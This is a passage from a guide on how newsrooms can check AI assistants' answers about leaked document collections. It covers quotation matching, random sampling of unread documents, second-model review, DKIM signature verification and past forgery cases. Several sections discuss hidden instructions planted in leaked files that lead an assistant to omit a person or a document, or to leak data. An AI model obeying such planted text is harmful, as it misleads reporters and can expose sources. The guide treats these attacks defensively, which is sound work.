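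The scoring was strict because a citation at the end of a passage was treated as covering every uncited sentence before it, and the language model used as a judge failed any doubtful fact. The same rules applied at every search limit, so they probably don't explain the whole decline.

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a newsroom's work because it tests models on long PDFs. The test put 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs to 20 models and required them to mark the part of the page that supported each answer. GPT-5.4 scored 87 out of 100 for its answers, but 59 when the marked part also had to be right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 76 on this combined measure. The best open-weight model scored 72 for its answers but only 22.5 on the combined measure. A newsroom that runs an open-weight model locally to protect a source should therefore expect many correct answers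 that cite the wrong passage.

Errors like these make tampering harder to detect, because a missing fact may be an ordinary omission. Suppose an assistant leaves a certain payment out of half its long summaries, and a hidden instruction raises that to three-quarters. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the newsroom would need nearly 60 summaries produced with the tampered document in the collection and as many produced without it. It would have to suspect that document before it could make the comparison.

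### Checking what the answer says

On 14 April 2026 the New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader, as calling politicians who switch parties "turncoats". According to *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, the quotation stayed online until 1 May. The editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, explains that an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation. The note says the reporter should have checked. The Times already expected its reporters to go back to the original material, but this reporter did not follow that rule.

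Software can do part of this checking every time. A short program can search the cited document for each quotation in an answer and report an exact match, a near match or no match. A search of the speech for "turncoats" would have found nothing. The program should ignore differences in spacing, line breaks and quotation mark style.

Near matches are harder, because OCR misreads letters and an exact comparison would reject many genuine quotations from scans. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a program that accepts a citation if its title is at least 0.9 similar to that of a real publication. That threshold is reasonable for titles but too loose for evidence. Deleting "not" and a space from "The finance director did not approve the March payment to the consultant" removes four of 72 characters, so the false version is still about 0.94 similar to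 the true one. A person should check every near match, with the differences highlighted.

Near matches don't arise if ordinary software copies the passage from the file, as in the isolated design. Onweller and colleagues mention that Anthropic's software can return the exact position of a cited passage. The program should also compare the passage with OCR of the displayed page, in case the assistant has quoted hidden text.

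A perfect match proves only that the words are in the document. The reporter still has to open each cited page as displayed and check whether it supports the claim. Onweller and colleagues used an ordinary program to extract every claim with its citation, and a newsroom could do the same to make a checklist, with uncited sentences at the top. The number of citations is a poor guide to quality. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often of six models but ranked third in accuracy, while GPT-5 cited them second most often but ranked fifth.

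Reporters also need to read the text around the cited passage. Checking that a single sentence matches the file won't reveal the errors that Hagar and colleagues found most often, such as an opinion presented without saying whose it was. The previous message in an e-mail thread may show that the writer was joking, quoting somebody else or answering a different question. George Zornick told the Reuters Institute that his team at the Guardian starts from screenshots of Epstein e-mails on social media, finds the original document and builds up the context before reporting on it. The same article suggests checking a meeting mentioned in an e-mail against flight logs. These checks don't establish whether the cited document is genuine.

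### Sampling what the assistant set aside

A BBC listener found an important lead in the Epstein files while searching for initials, shortened names and places. It was an e-mail suggesting that Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, formerly Prince Andrew, had shared confidential documents with Epstein while serving as a British trade envoy. Her tip led to a BBC story. The newsroom had missed the e-mail, even though it had its own database and a team searching for mentions of the royal family.

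Someone who checks only the documents an assistant selected can't tell what it missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this by comparing two collections in which the selected documents are identical. In the first, none of the remaining documents are relevant, and in the second, all of them are. A reader who sees only the selected documents can't distinguish the two collections, so the reader has to read some of the rest to put any useful limit on what the search missed.

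In litigation, each side often has to hand over all relevant documents, and lawyers use software to help find them. To check what the software missed, reviewers read a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to hand over or review. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, calls this an elusion test. The share of relevant documents in the sample gives an estimate of the share in the whole set.

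A newsroom can do the same with an assistant. One that cites ten documents has set aside practically the whole example trove, so the pile has about 200,000 documents. If m of them matter and a reporter reads n at random, the chance of reading at least one that matters is approximately:

1 − (1 − n / 200,000)^m

A random sample of 1,000 documents has about a 10 percent chance (1 − 0.995^20) of including at least one of the 20 forged or altered documents. Raising that chance to 95 percent requires a sample of about 27,800.

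A reporter can also use this calculation to work out how many important documents a sample may have missed. If they read 3,000 random documents and find none that matter, the trove could still contain up to about 200. If it did contain 200, a sample of this size would include at least one about 95 percent of the time. The table shows how many documents a reporter would need to read to rule out different numbers of missed documents with 95 percent confidence, assuming the sample contains none that matter.

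| Missed documents to rule out | Random documents to read | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 600 | 20 hours |
| 200 or more | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 20 or more | 27,800 | 930 hours |
| Even one | 190,000 | 6,300 hours |

Lawyers have often used a sample of 2,399 documents. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), that is enough to estimate the share of relevant documents in the pile within 2 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. In the example trove, 2 percentage points is 4,000 documents. Even if the sample contained nothing relevant, about 250 relevant documents could remain, and the sample would have had only a 21 percent chance of including any of the 20 forgeries. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) similarly objects that samples of 385 or 2,400 may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

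A sample that contains no relevant documents can make a search look much better than it was. Suppose the assistant found 100 relevant documents, and a reporter sampled 3,000 of the others and found none. About 200 could still remain among the unsampled documents, so the assistant may have found only a third of the total. ACEDS warns that testing only the discarded documents can overestimate the share found, and recommends also sampling those that reviewers have already read.

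The newsroom has to settle the question and the method before anyone reads the sample. If the reporters find a missed document and use it to improve their search, they need a fresh sample to test the new search. They should also read the sampled pages as displayed, since a faulty text layer may be why the assistant missed a document.

All these figures assume that readers recognise what they are looking for. Forgeries are meant to look genuine, and a reader who recognises only half of those they see would need about 55,600 documents instead of 27,800. Readers also disagree about relevance. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed a test on 45,004 documents from the opioid industry. An expert had read a random 1,000 and marked 73 as relevant. The lawyers who did the first review had rejected 34 percent of the documents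 the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61 percent of those the lawyers had accepted.

A commercial generative AI tool found 88 percent of the documents in the sample that the expert judged relevant. Across the whole collection, it would have missed about 400 relevant documents. Only 29 percent of the documents it selected were relevant. An older kind of machine learning matched the tool after training on 2,000 of the lawyers' decisions. Such a program could give a newsroom a useful second search. It scores documents without following written instructions, so it won't obey an injected command to ignore a document, although carefully chosen words might still lower that document's score.

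### Reading more where a mistake would matter most

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that a method whose guarantee holds wherever the missed documents are cannot require much less reading than random sampling. But a reporter often has some idea where they are. A forger who wants a memo to affect the March payment story will probably date it near March, mention the consultant, and put it in the mailbox of someone involved.

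Suppose 2,000 documents in the example trove meet those conditions, including five of the 20 forgeries. A random sample of 1,000 from these 2,000 would have about a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.5^5) of including at least one forgery, compared with 10 percent for a random 1,000 from the whole trove. Reading all 2,000 would take 67 hours. The reader would then see all five forgeries, but would still have to notice something wrong with them.

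The advantage disappears if the reporters are wrong about where to look, and a clean result in the 2,000 gives no information about the other 198,000, so it makes sense to read some of those too. If the team reads 800 of the 2,000 and 200 of the others, its chance of reading one of the five falls only to 92 percent. The 200 have almost no chance of including a forgery, but they may show that the search is missing a whole category, such as handwritten notes or messages in another language. The team needs to record the two samples separately, because combining them would misrepresent the trove as a whole.

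Ordinary software should choose which documents to check, using dates, senders, folders and a keyword index built from OCR. If the assistant chooses them, a planted instruction that made it leave a document out of its original answer could also make it leave that document out of the check. Reporters should read every document that supports an accusation they intend to publish, not just a sample, along with the messages around it.

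### Asking a second model

A second model can check an answer much faster than a person can. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a test of such checking, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 43 percent of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another company's model raised the total to 57 percent.

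The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better as a reviewer than the model that wrote the text. Even the mixed pair missed 43 percent of the errors.

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A newsroom that picks the two best models may therefore get less independence than it expects.

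Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts this overlap into a number of independent opinions. If k models have an average correlation r between their errors, their effective number is:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 when they judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent opinions. At the same correlation, two models would be worth 1.4 independent opinions, and adding more models could never raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, but independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong. Kohli included some sentence pairs that people disagree about and took the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the "errors" are matters of judgement.

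Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten other models, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent models. They recommend estimating the shared errors from a small set of examples with trusted answers before relying on a vote.

When a collection contains planted material, the documents can make two models' answers correlate more than any similarity between the models does. If both models correctly read the forged memo about the March payment, both will name the finance director. The second model can catch a reading error, such as a wrong date or an opinion presented as fact, but its agreement is not evidence that the memo is true.

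Two models also fail together if they rely on the same text extraction or search results. A more independent check would give the second model page images and a separate search, and withhold the first model's answer until the second has written its own. Hidden instructions may still affect both models, since some attack templates in Gray Swan's competition worked on models from several companies.

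Asking a panel of models to judge claims from memory is a poor substitute for checking the documents. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies panels of models that all accept the same corrupted factual claims, and it checks risky acceptances against sources. In a newsroom, nearly every claim from a private leak would need that check, because no model could have learned the facts in training.

### Removing documents and adding test items

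A newsroom can also check an answer by removing one of the documents and asking the question again. Ma and colleagues did something similar when they built their test. They covered each piece of evidence in turn and classed it as crucial if a model could no longer answer correctly.

In the search about the March payment, the assistant received three passages, and the planted memo ranked first. If the newsroom removes the memo, the chief executive's "Fine by me, send it" becomes the third passage. The assistant might then name the chief executive or say that the documents don't settle the question. Either change would show that the original answer depended on one memo, which the reporters should authenticate before doing anything else. The test can't show whether the memo is false, because removing a genuine confession would change the answer just as much.

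Removing passages can also help find a hidden instruction to leave somebody out. If the model received 20 passages and a businessman is unexpectedly missing from its answer, the newsroom can remove ten and see whether his name reappears. That shows which ten contain the instruction, and the newsroom can keep halving the group until one passage is left. With one instruction and a perfectly consistent model, this would take about five rounds. Real models' answers vary, so each round needs several runs. Schellmann's team repeated every request five times for the same reason.

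Removing one document at a time fails when several documents support the same falsehood. Removing one of five near-copies may not change the assistant's answer, so the newsroom has to remove all five at once. Ma and colleagues had a similar difficulty and discarded questions for which no single piece of evidence was crucial. Removing documents also doesn't help if the assistant never retrieved the one that matters.

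A newsroom can measure how often the assistant misses important documents by asking questions that should lead to documents reporters already know are important, then counting how many it finds. Genuine documents that reporters discovered by hand are the safest choice for this test. If the assistant finds all of 50 such documents, the newsroom can be 95 percent confident that the assistant misses no more than about 6 percent of similar ones. If it finds all of 20, the limit is about 14 percent.

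A newsroom can use invented documents to run tests that it can't run with documents known to be genuine, such as whether an assistant obeys a harmless hidden instruction to leave out a made-up name. The invented documents need to be clearly labelled, listed by hash, and kept in a separate copy of the index. Otherwise the newsroom would be adding false documents to its own evidence, and a reporter might later quote one.

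Both kinds of test item are limited to failures the newsroom has already imagined or documents somebody could find without the assistant. The e-mail that the BBC's listener found would not have been on anyone's list until she found it. Random samples cover such surprises better but need far more reading.

### Reporters who trust a fluent answer

Every check depends on a person willing to reject what the assistant wrote. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Believe or Not To Believe* by asking people to judge answers that an AI system had extracted from three articles about endangered animals. The researchers had made 30 percent of the answers wrong. Some participants received the full article, some the three most relevant paragraphs, and some a language model's explanation of the answer.

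People who read selected paragraphs were about as accurate as those who read the full article, and took less time per answer. People who read explanations were also quick, but they accepted more answers and missed more of the wrong ones. This was a harsh test of explanations because the prompt told the model to justify each answer, but it resembles a reporter asking an assistant why it reached a conclusion. Irons and colleagues think that, for complicated answers, people may be more accurate if they read the whole document rather than selected paragraphs.

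*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested features meant to make people think harder before they accept AI-written drafts. Participants generally judged the drafts less accurately when the researchers had added errors than when there were none. A checker who approves nearly every answer will look reliable while the assistant's answers are correct.

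Experience seems to help people notice failures. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports that 85.6 percent of failures were invisible in conversations with the least skilled users, compared with 22.1 percent for highly skilled users. The skilled users had failures more often, 64 percent of the time compared with 24 percent, partly because they challenged the assistant more. Multiplying the rates gives invisible failures in about 14 percent of cases for skilled users and 21 percent for the least skilled, a much smaller gap than the first two figures suggest. Even a trained reporter will still miss some failures.

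A newsroom can measure how often its reporters miss errors by copying the design that Irons and colleagues used. In a training exercise, an editor changes some of an assistant's answers, keeps a list of the changes, and counts how many the reporters catch. Because a program can already catch false quotations, the changes should also include missing attributions and names. For real stories, the checking screen can show the cited page first and the assistant's sentence only after the reporter has written down what the page says.

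## Deciding whether a document is genuine and what to publish

After confirming that the cited page supports the assistant's answer, a reporter still has to authenticate the document. The table lists the main methods, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Method | What a good result shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an independently held original | Nobody changed the text after the two copies separated | Both copies may come from one altered file |
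| Cryptographic signature | The signed text is the same as when the server sent it | An intruder may have used the account or the signing key |
| Provenance | Who had a chance to alter the document | The source may lie or not know |
| Records outside the trove | Particular facts in the document are true | A forger can build on true facts |
| Physical signs and metadata | The paper, typeface or file fits its supposed date | Copying destroys many signs, and a forger can imitate others |
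| Response of the people named | They admit it, or point out a specific error | They may lie, forget or decline to answer |

The ranking of evidence can depend on the story. A bank record of a payment may be stronger evidence than an e-mail about it, even one with a valid signature, because the writer of the e-mail could have been mistaken or lying.

The second copy used for comparison should come from somebody who had nothing to do with the leak, as David Satter's originals did. Two copies with a shared history are weaker evidence. Bloomberg News and DDoSecrets, a group that archives leaks, each hold a copy of an e-mail account that belonged to Jeffrey Epstein, and according to beSpacific, Bloomberg's seems to be slightly newer. Comparing them could reveal changes made after the first copy was taken, but a forgery placed in the account earlier would be in both. With e-mail, the other correspondent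 is often the easiest independent source for a second copy to find.

### How e-mail signatures work

Many mail servers sign outgoing messages using DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), a system designed to help other servers filter spam. Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, set out the procedure:

1. The sending server computes a hash of the message body, including any attachments.
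2. It computes a second hash from the first one and selected headers. These must include the "From" line, and the standard strongly advises including the date and subject.
3. It signs the second hash with a secret key. It then adds the signature to the headers, along with its domain, such as example.com, and a label for the key.
4. Anyone who has the message can use the domain and label to look up the matching public key online, recompute both hashes and test the signature.

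A valid signature shows that a server with the domain's secret key signed this text and that nobody has changed it since, because changing a word makes the test fail. It doesn't show who typed the message or whether it is true. A thief with an employee's password can send a message that the company's server will sign. Somebody who expects a mailbox to leak can also e-mail a false claim to its owner, and the signature will be valid because the sender's own provider signed it.

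The cryptographer Jon Callas pointed out a more serious problem in a message quoted in *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered* (grarpamp, 2016). Someone who has hacked a mail system and taken its messages probably has the signing key too, and can sign new messages with old dates. This is a larger risk for a company that runs its own server than for a Gmail user, because breaking into one Gmail account doesn't give the intruder Google's key. Crocker and colleagues caution that DKIM is not meant to be strong proof of authorship or contents. They also describe an optional setting that makes a server sign only the first part of the body, so anyone can add text at the end without invalidating the signature. Newsroom software should flag messages signed this way.

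A missing DKIM signature is little evidence of forgery, because DKIM is optional and older messages often have no signature. Bloomberg verified signatures on about 45 percent of the Epstein account's messages from 2013 to 2022, and the share rose from about 20 percent in 2013 to nearly two-thirds by 2020. Copies in a "Sent" folder normally have no signature, because the server adds it as the message leaves. Mailing lists can break signatures by adding a footer, and anyone can delete one. Converting an e-mail to PDF also removes the signature, and most official releases arrive as PDFs.

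A forger who alters a signed e-mail can delete the signature and hope that nobody finds its absence odd. Reporters can compare a damaging message that has no valid signature with others from the same sender and month. If nearly all of the others have valid signatures, the reporters should look for another copy of the damaging message.

Failed checks are also weak evidence of forgery. Roush (2025) reports in *How Bloomberg reported on the Epstein emails* that Bloomberg examined the authentication results mail servers had recorded in the headers and found that less than 1 percent were failures. Its reporters reviewed the failures by hand and found no sign of foul play. They also checked that the header formats matched what each provider used at the time. Bloomberg News (2025) concluded that it had strongly authenticated part of the collection and found no meaningful evidence of fakery, although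 somebody had deleted some of the e-mails.

### Finding old keys without alerting anyone

Mail providers change their keys and often overwrite the old public ones, which reporters need to check old messages. ZK Email's *The DKIM Public Key Archive* (2024) describes a collection of about a million keys, and a way to recover a lost key from two messages signed with it. For a common type of key, a signature s on a hash m satisfies this equation, in which e is a known number, n is the main part of the public key and k is some whole number:

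s^e = m + k × n

Subtracting m from s^e therefore gives a multiple of n. Two messages give two such multiples, and their greatest common divisor is n, sometimes multiplied by a small factor that is easy to remove.

Both messages used to recover the key should come from outside the leak. If a forger invented a key and signed two false e-mails with it, using those e-mails would recover the forger's key, and both would pass. They would fail if checked against a key recovered from messages in an unrelated person's mailbox.

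Looking up a key can also reveal that someone is checking the message. Crocker and colleagues warn that a sender can give each message its own key label and watch for requests for that label. A newsroom investigating the owner of a mail domain should therefore look up keys in an archive it has already downloaded.

Some cryptographers would like old e-mail signatures to lose their value as proof. Specter, Park and Green argue in *KeyForge* that DKIM makes stolen e-mail more useful to blackmailers because it lets them prove that messages are authentic. In a 2020 post on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University asked Google to publish its old secret keys so that anybody could forge old messages. Reporters would then lose a useful way to authenticate e-mail. Green acknowledges that news organisations, including ProPublica and the Associated Press, have relied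 on it. A newsroom that had already left a hash of its files with a lawyer could still show that it held the signed messages before the keys became public.

### The Hunter Biden laptop

On 14 October 2020, less than three weeks before Joe Biden was elected president, the New York Post published e-mails from a laptop that had supposedly belonged to his son Hunter. The Washington Post asked Donald Trump's allies Rudy Giuliani and Steve Bannon for a copy of the data, but they rebuffed or ignored its requests, according to a passage quoted by Fox News. In 2021 the Washington Post obtained a portable drive from a political researcher who had once worked for Bannon. It asked Green and another security expert, Jake Williams, to examine the drive independently.

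Green and Williams used signatures to verify nearly 22,000 of the nearly 129,000 e-mails, or about 17 percent, according to The Washington Post's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022). They could reach no firm conclusion about most of the rest. Further passages from the Post, reproduced in emptywheel's *What that Report Purportedly Authenticating the “Hunter Biden” “Laptop” Really Said* (2022), explain why. People other than Biden had written files to the drive, both before and after the first news stories, and handling of the drive had deleted logs that could have shown tampering. Williams found no evidence of tampering but noted that some evidence that might have revealed it was missing.

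The verified messages included some about Biden's dealings with a Chinese energy company. The most widely discussed e-mail, which mentioned a share for "the big guy", had no signature to verify. One of its recipients, Tony Bobulinski, had said in 2020 that it was genuine, but he was by then publicly accusing the Bidens. The experts thought the verified e-mails from Burisma, a Ukrainian energy company, were probably authentic, but a security firm had reported that Burisma's systems had been hacked, so an intruder might have been able to forge its signatures.

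The paper also looked for evidence outside the drive. Swedish government records confirmed e-mails about an office that Biden had rented, and bank documents obtained by Senate investigators supported other e-mails.

Later evidence strengthened the case that the laptop itself was real. At Hunter Biden's trial in 2024, an FBI agent testified that its serial number matched Apple's records for his account. But that match doesn't authenticate every file on every copy. CBS News, which commissioned a review of a different copy, reported that some circulating copies seemed to have gained data after April 2019, when Biden had supposedly left the laptop at a repair shop.

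Verifying part of a collection can make the rest slightly more suspect. Suppose signatures verify 17 percent of the example trove, or 34,000 documents, and none of the 20 forgeries is among them. All 20 must then be among the other 166,000, so the chance that a random unverified document is forged rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 8,300. That chance is still tiny, but verifying the other documents provides no evidence that the unverified one a reporter wants to quote is genuine.

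### What CBS could not learn from photocopies

On 8 September 2004, CBS broadcast a report based on memos apparently written in the early 1970s by Jerry Killian, who had been George W. Bush's commander in the Texas Air National Guard. The memos suggested that Bush had disobeyed an order and received special treatment. Killian had died in 1984. CBS had only copies, which it got from Bill Burkett, a retired Guard officer.

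Within hours, people online argued that the even letter spacing and small raised "th" looked like Microsoft Word rather than an office typewriter. Experts disagreed about what typewriters of that period could do, but they had only photocopies, so they couldn't examine the ink, the paper or the dents that typewriter keys leave. One examiner hired by CBS had compared a signature with known examples and thought it was Killian's. That was weak evidence that the memos were genuine, since anyone can copy a real signature onto another page before photocopying it.

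The memos' provenance was also weak. Burkett first told CBS that he had got them from another former guardsman, then admitted that this was untrue and named a woman whom CBS could not find. He said he had copied the papers he was given and then burned them.

CBS had also read too much into the response of the people named. On the morning of the broadcast, it had shown the memos to a White House official, who answered questions without disputing that the memos were genuine. The producers treated this as support, although the official had no originals to compare them with either. A general who had been Killian's superior seemed to confirm the contents when a producer read them to him over the phone, but after seeing the memos he said he thought they were fakes.

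CBS defended the report for 12 days before saying that it could not prove the memos authentic and should not have used them. Dick Thornburgh, a former US attorney general, and Louis Boccardi, a former head of the Associated Press, investigated for the network. In January 2005 they reported serious failures in the network's checking but did not conclude with certainty that the memos were forged. CBS dismissed the producer and asked three executives to resign.

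A language model could have made the memos about Bush's National Guard service harder to judge by finding real Guard records about him that were consistent with them. A reporter who read only the model's summary of the memos would also have missed their odd typeface.

### Why small edits pass

Even professional document reviewers miss forgeries when most of the content is real. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to change the names, addresses and account numbers in 47 genuine financial documents, leaving the amounts and dates unchanged. Three experienced loan reviewers, who were not told about the changes, made 132 judgements on the forged files.

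Only 14 judgements, or 10.6 percent, included a reason that pointed to an actual edit. All 14 concerned numbers that didn't match, such as two versions of one account number. Reviewers also complained about backgrounds and cropping, but these looked the same in the genuine statements.

| Mismatched numbers in the forged file | Judgements | Judgements that cited real evidence of the forgery |
|---|---|---|
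| Within the file | 23 | 9 |
| Only between this file and others | 78 | 5 |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

The study used three poorly paid reviewers and no genuine files for comparison, so it can't provide a general detection rate. Scam.ai, the fraud-detection company behind it, also has an interest in showing that people miss forgeries. But its results are consistent with the Satter case.

Checking more facts may not help much. Suppose a memo contains 40 checkable facts and a forger has changed one. A reporter who checks ten at random has a 75 percent chance of missing it. If that happens, the ten confirmed facts will make the reporter more confident in the memo. A careful forger would also change something that outside records don't cover. The reporter should therefore start with the fact that the story depends on, such as the amount of the payment or the name of the person who approved it.

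### What language models can add

Language models are well suited to the kind of check that caught some of Ren and colleagues' forgeries. If the model fills in a separate form for each document, as in the isolated design, an ordinary program can compare the dates, account numbers, job titles and addresses. It might flag a memo that gives someone a title they received a year later, or a letter postmarked after its supposed author's death, as the Epstein letter was. It will also flag many honest mistakes and OCR errors, and it can't catch a forgery that is consistent throughout.

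Models are less reliable at spotting visual tampering. *TextShield-R1* (2026) reports that general models that read images struggle to detect tiny traces of editing and to locate the altered text, and *From Sharp Eyes to Expert Mind* (2026) found that they do worse than specialised forensic programs. But many of those programs look for sharp edges around the altered words, which AI image editing can remove, according to *Beyond Natural Images* (2026). Both general models and specialised detectors were unreliable on the 600 AI-made notices, invoices and chat records in *SynCred-Bench* (2026). None of these tests measured how well a model finds a few forgeries in a large leak.

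Models are much better at recognising AI-written prose. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text* that Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97 percent of texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. Such detection could expose a forged memo dated before about 2020, when hardly anyone could have written it with AI. In a recent document, AI-written prose is no sign of forgery, because many people now write ordinary e-mails with AI.

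At Carbon's error rate, the example trove would produce about 20 false alarms. If a language model had written all 20 forgeries from scratch, Carbon would find about 19 of them, so roughly half the flagged documents would be forgeries. A forger who only adds a row to a genuine budget would leave almost no AI prose to find. A newsroom that needs a local model would get worse results. In a smaller sample, Qwen3.8 27B caught 89.5 percent of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged about 0.4 percent of the fully human ones. At that rate, the trove would produce about 800 false alarms.

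A false date might also mislead the detector. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it predated language models. When it made this argument about AI-written prose based on a person's ideas, its accuracy fell from 80 to 35 percent. But changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents changed hardly any of its verdicts, so it may have used the date to justify its verdicts more often than to reach them. Still, removing dates before the test has little downside.

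Style can sometimes identify a particular author. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of 55 percent of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. But Opus 5.5 was right about less than 2 percent of texts by people it labelled as unfamiliar, and most employees in a leak would fall into that group. Desai and colleagues gave the models no writing samples, whereas a newsroom could supply hundreds of messages from the same person. However, a forger with the same mailbox could use those messages to imitate the person's style. Reporters also need to be careful about quoting the leaker's covering note, because its style could identify a leaker who has published a lot online.

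### Rules for publishing hacked material

Most newsroom rules on corroboration concern human sources. With rare exceptions, the Associated Press wants more than one source for information from people it doesn't name. Under the BBC's editorial guidelines, staff should be reluctant to rely on one source and should give people a chance to answer serious allegations. For a leak, the second source has to come from outside the leaked collection, because a forger who altered or planted one e-mail on a hacked server may have done the same with another.

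The Washington Post's test for the laptop e-mails was more suitable because it used both signatures and outside information. Bloomberg had four independent experts review its methods. Neither approach would have been fast enough for a leak on the eve of an election.

The Stanford scholars Janine Zacharia and Andrew Grotto wrote guidelines for this situation. They want journalists to consider where material came from and why somebody released it, according to Stanford News' *Journalists must understand provenance, motivation when reporting disinformation, Stanford researchers urge* (2020). They ask newsrooms to give up the "Pentagon Papers principle", their name for the idea that authentic and newsworthy material is enough to justify a story. They also ask newsrooms to cover the hacker's campaign as prominently as the documents. Marty Baron, then editor of the Washington Post, linked to the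 guidelines in a memo to staff before the 2020 election, according to Stanford Journalism's *Stanford playbook outlines how journalists can avoid spreading disinformation*.

This differs from the two-source approach because it applies even when every document is genuine. But a newsroom can disclose a hacker's motive only if it knows who the hacker is. In October 2020, 51 former intelligence officials wrote that the laptop story looked like a Russian operation, but admitted they had no evidence of Russian involvement. Many news organisations held back, and The Washington Post's *The forgotten — and ignored — context* describes the lasting frustration this caused on the American right. Holding back was reasonable while nobody would hand over the data, but the officials' guess was a poor reason for it, and reporters should have told readers that the origin was unknown.

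There is a good case for publishing genuine documents even if a hostile state supplied them. Evidence of a bribe is just as important if a foreign spy found it. Ordinary sources have selfish motives too. If newsrooms refused all hacked material, officials could suppress true stories by blaming a foreign government. Somebody else would probably publish the documents anyway, with less checking. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Responsibly Report on Hacks and Disinformation* accepts that hacked material is often newsworthy and that expecting reporters to ignore it conflicts with journalism's core principles.

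The main objection to publishing hacked documents is that the state behind the hack chooses what the public sees and when. For example, it may hack two parties and release files from only one. A reporter can mention this but can't show readers what is missing. Coverage also rewards the theft. Brookings' *How to report on hacks and disinformation* describes the dilemma that authentic documents can serve the public interest and the hacker's operation at once.

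American newsrooms faced this choice in 2024, when someone using the name Robert sent several of them internal files from Trump's campaign, including a 271-page study of JD Vance's weaknesses as a candidate. The US government blamed Iran for hacking the campaign. Politico, the New York Times and the Washington Post did not publish the study. Politico said the origin of the files was more newsworthy than their contents, and the Washington Post's editor said the material didn't seem new enough. The independent journalist Ken Klippenstein published the study that September.

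That decision seems right for a file of mostly public information, but it would have been wrong if the file had contained solid proof of a crime. The case for publishing is strongest when a document reveals an important fact that evidence outside the hack confirms. A newsroom can then report that fact, explain near the top of the story how it got the document, and leave out private details about bystanders. It shouldn't cut its checking short to meet the hacker's timetable, even if that means publishing after a vote.

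### When a newsroom finds a plant

The newsroom should first make sure nobody deletes the planted document. It should save the sealed original, the converted copy, the unaltered search index, and the logs of every question, then work with a second index that leaves the document out. If the document contained hidden instructions and the assistant had network access, the technical staff should immediately check whether any data left the system, because a source may need a warning.

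The list of hashes made on arrival helps narrow down who inserted the document. If its hash is on the list, the document was already in the files when they arrived, and the suspects include the organisation that owned them, any hacker or go-between, and the source. If it isn't, somebody added or changed the document afterwards, perhaps on a platform shared with other newsrooms. The source may have unknowingly passed on the forgery, so an accusation would be premature. A partner newsroom that received the files by another route may have a copy without the plant. Metadata can suggest a culprit, but a forger may have put it there to incriminate somebody else.

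Finding one planted document makes it more likely that there are others. In the example trove, 19 forgeries would remain after the team found the first. The team should look for files that were edited with the same software or share the same typeface, hiding method or unusual phrases, and for other documents that support the same claim.

Reporters then have to recheck every finding from a run in which the model read the planted document, whether or not the answer cited it, because the document may have displaced genuine passages or misdirected an agent's later searches. Suppose reporters find from the logs that the model received the forged memo about the March payment for 20 of 4,500 questions. Asking each of the 20 five more times with the new index takes 100 runs, and reporters can then concentrate on the answers that changed. They also need to check notes, spreadsheets and drafts based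 on the old answers.

Without logs, all 4,500 questions would be suspect. This is a good reason to keep logs at least until an investigation is over, although a court might demand them. If a published story relied on the planted material, the newsroom should correct the story as soon as it finds out, without waiting to learn who planted it.

The planted document may also be worth a story itself, as it was for Rachel Maddow. It is worth reporting if other newsrooms have the same files and might be deceived, or if there is good evidence of who made it. Showing the false and genuine versions side by side is usually clearest, but the headline shouldn't repeat the false accusation. If the source knowingly planted the document, editors will have to decide with a lawyer whether a promise of anonymity still applies, which is easier if they agreed on this with the source at the start.

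Hidden instructions can also provide a lead. An instruction to leave a businessman out of summaries suggests that somebody wanted to protect him, so reporters should read every document that mentions him. But his enemies could have planted it to make him look guilty, so the instruction alone is no reason to name him in a story.
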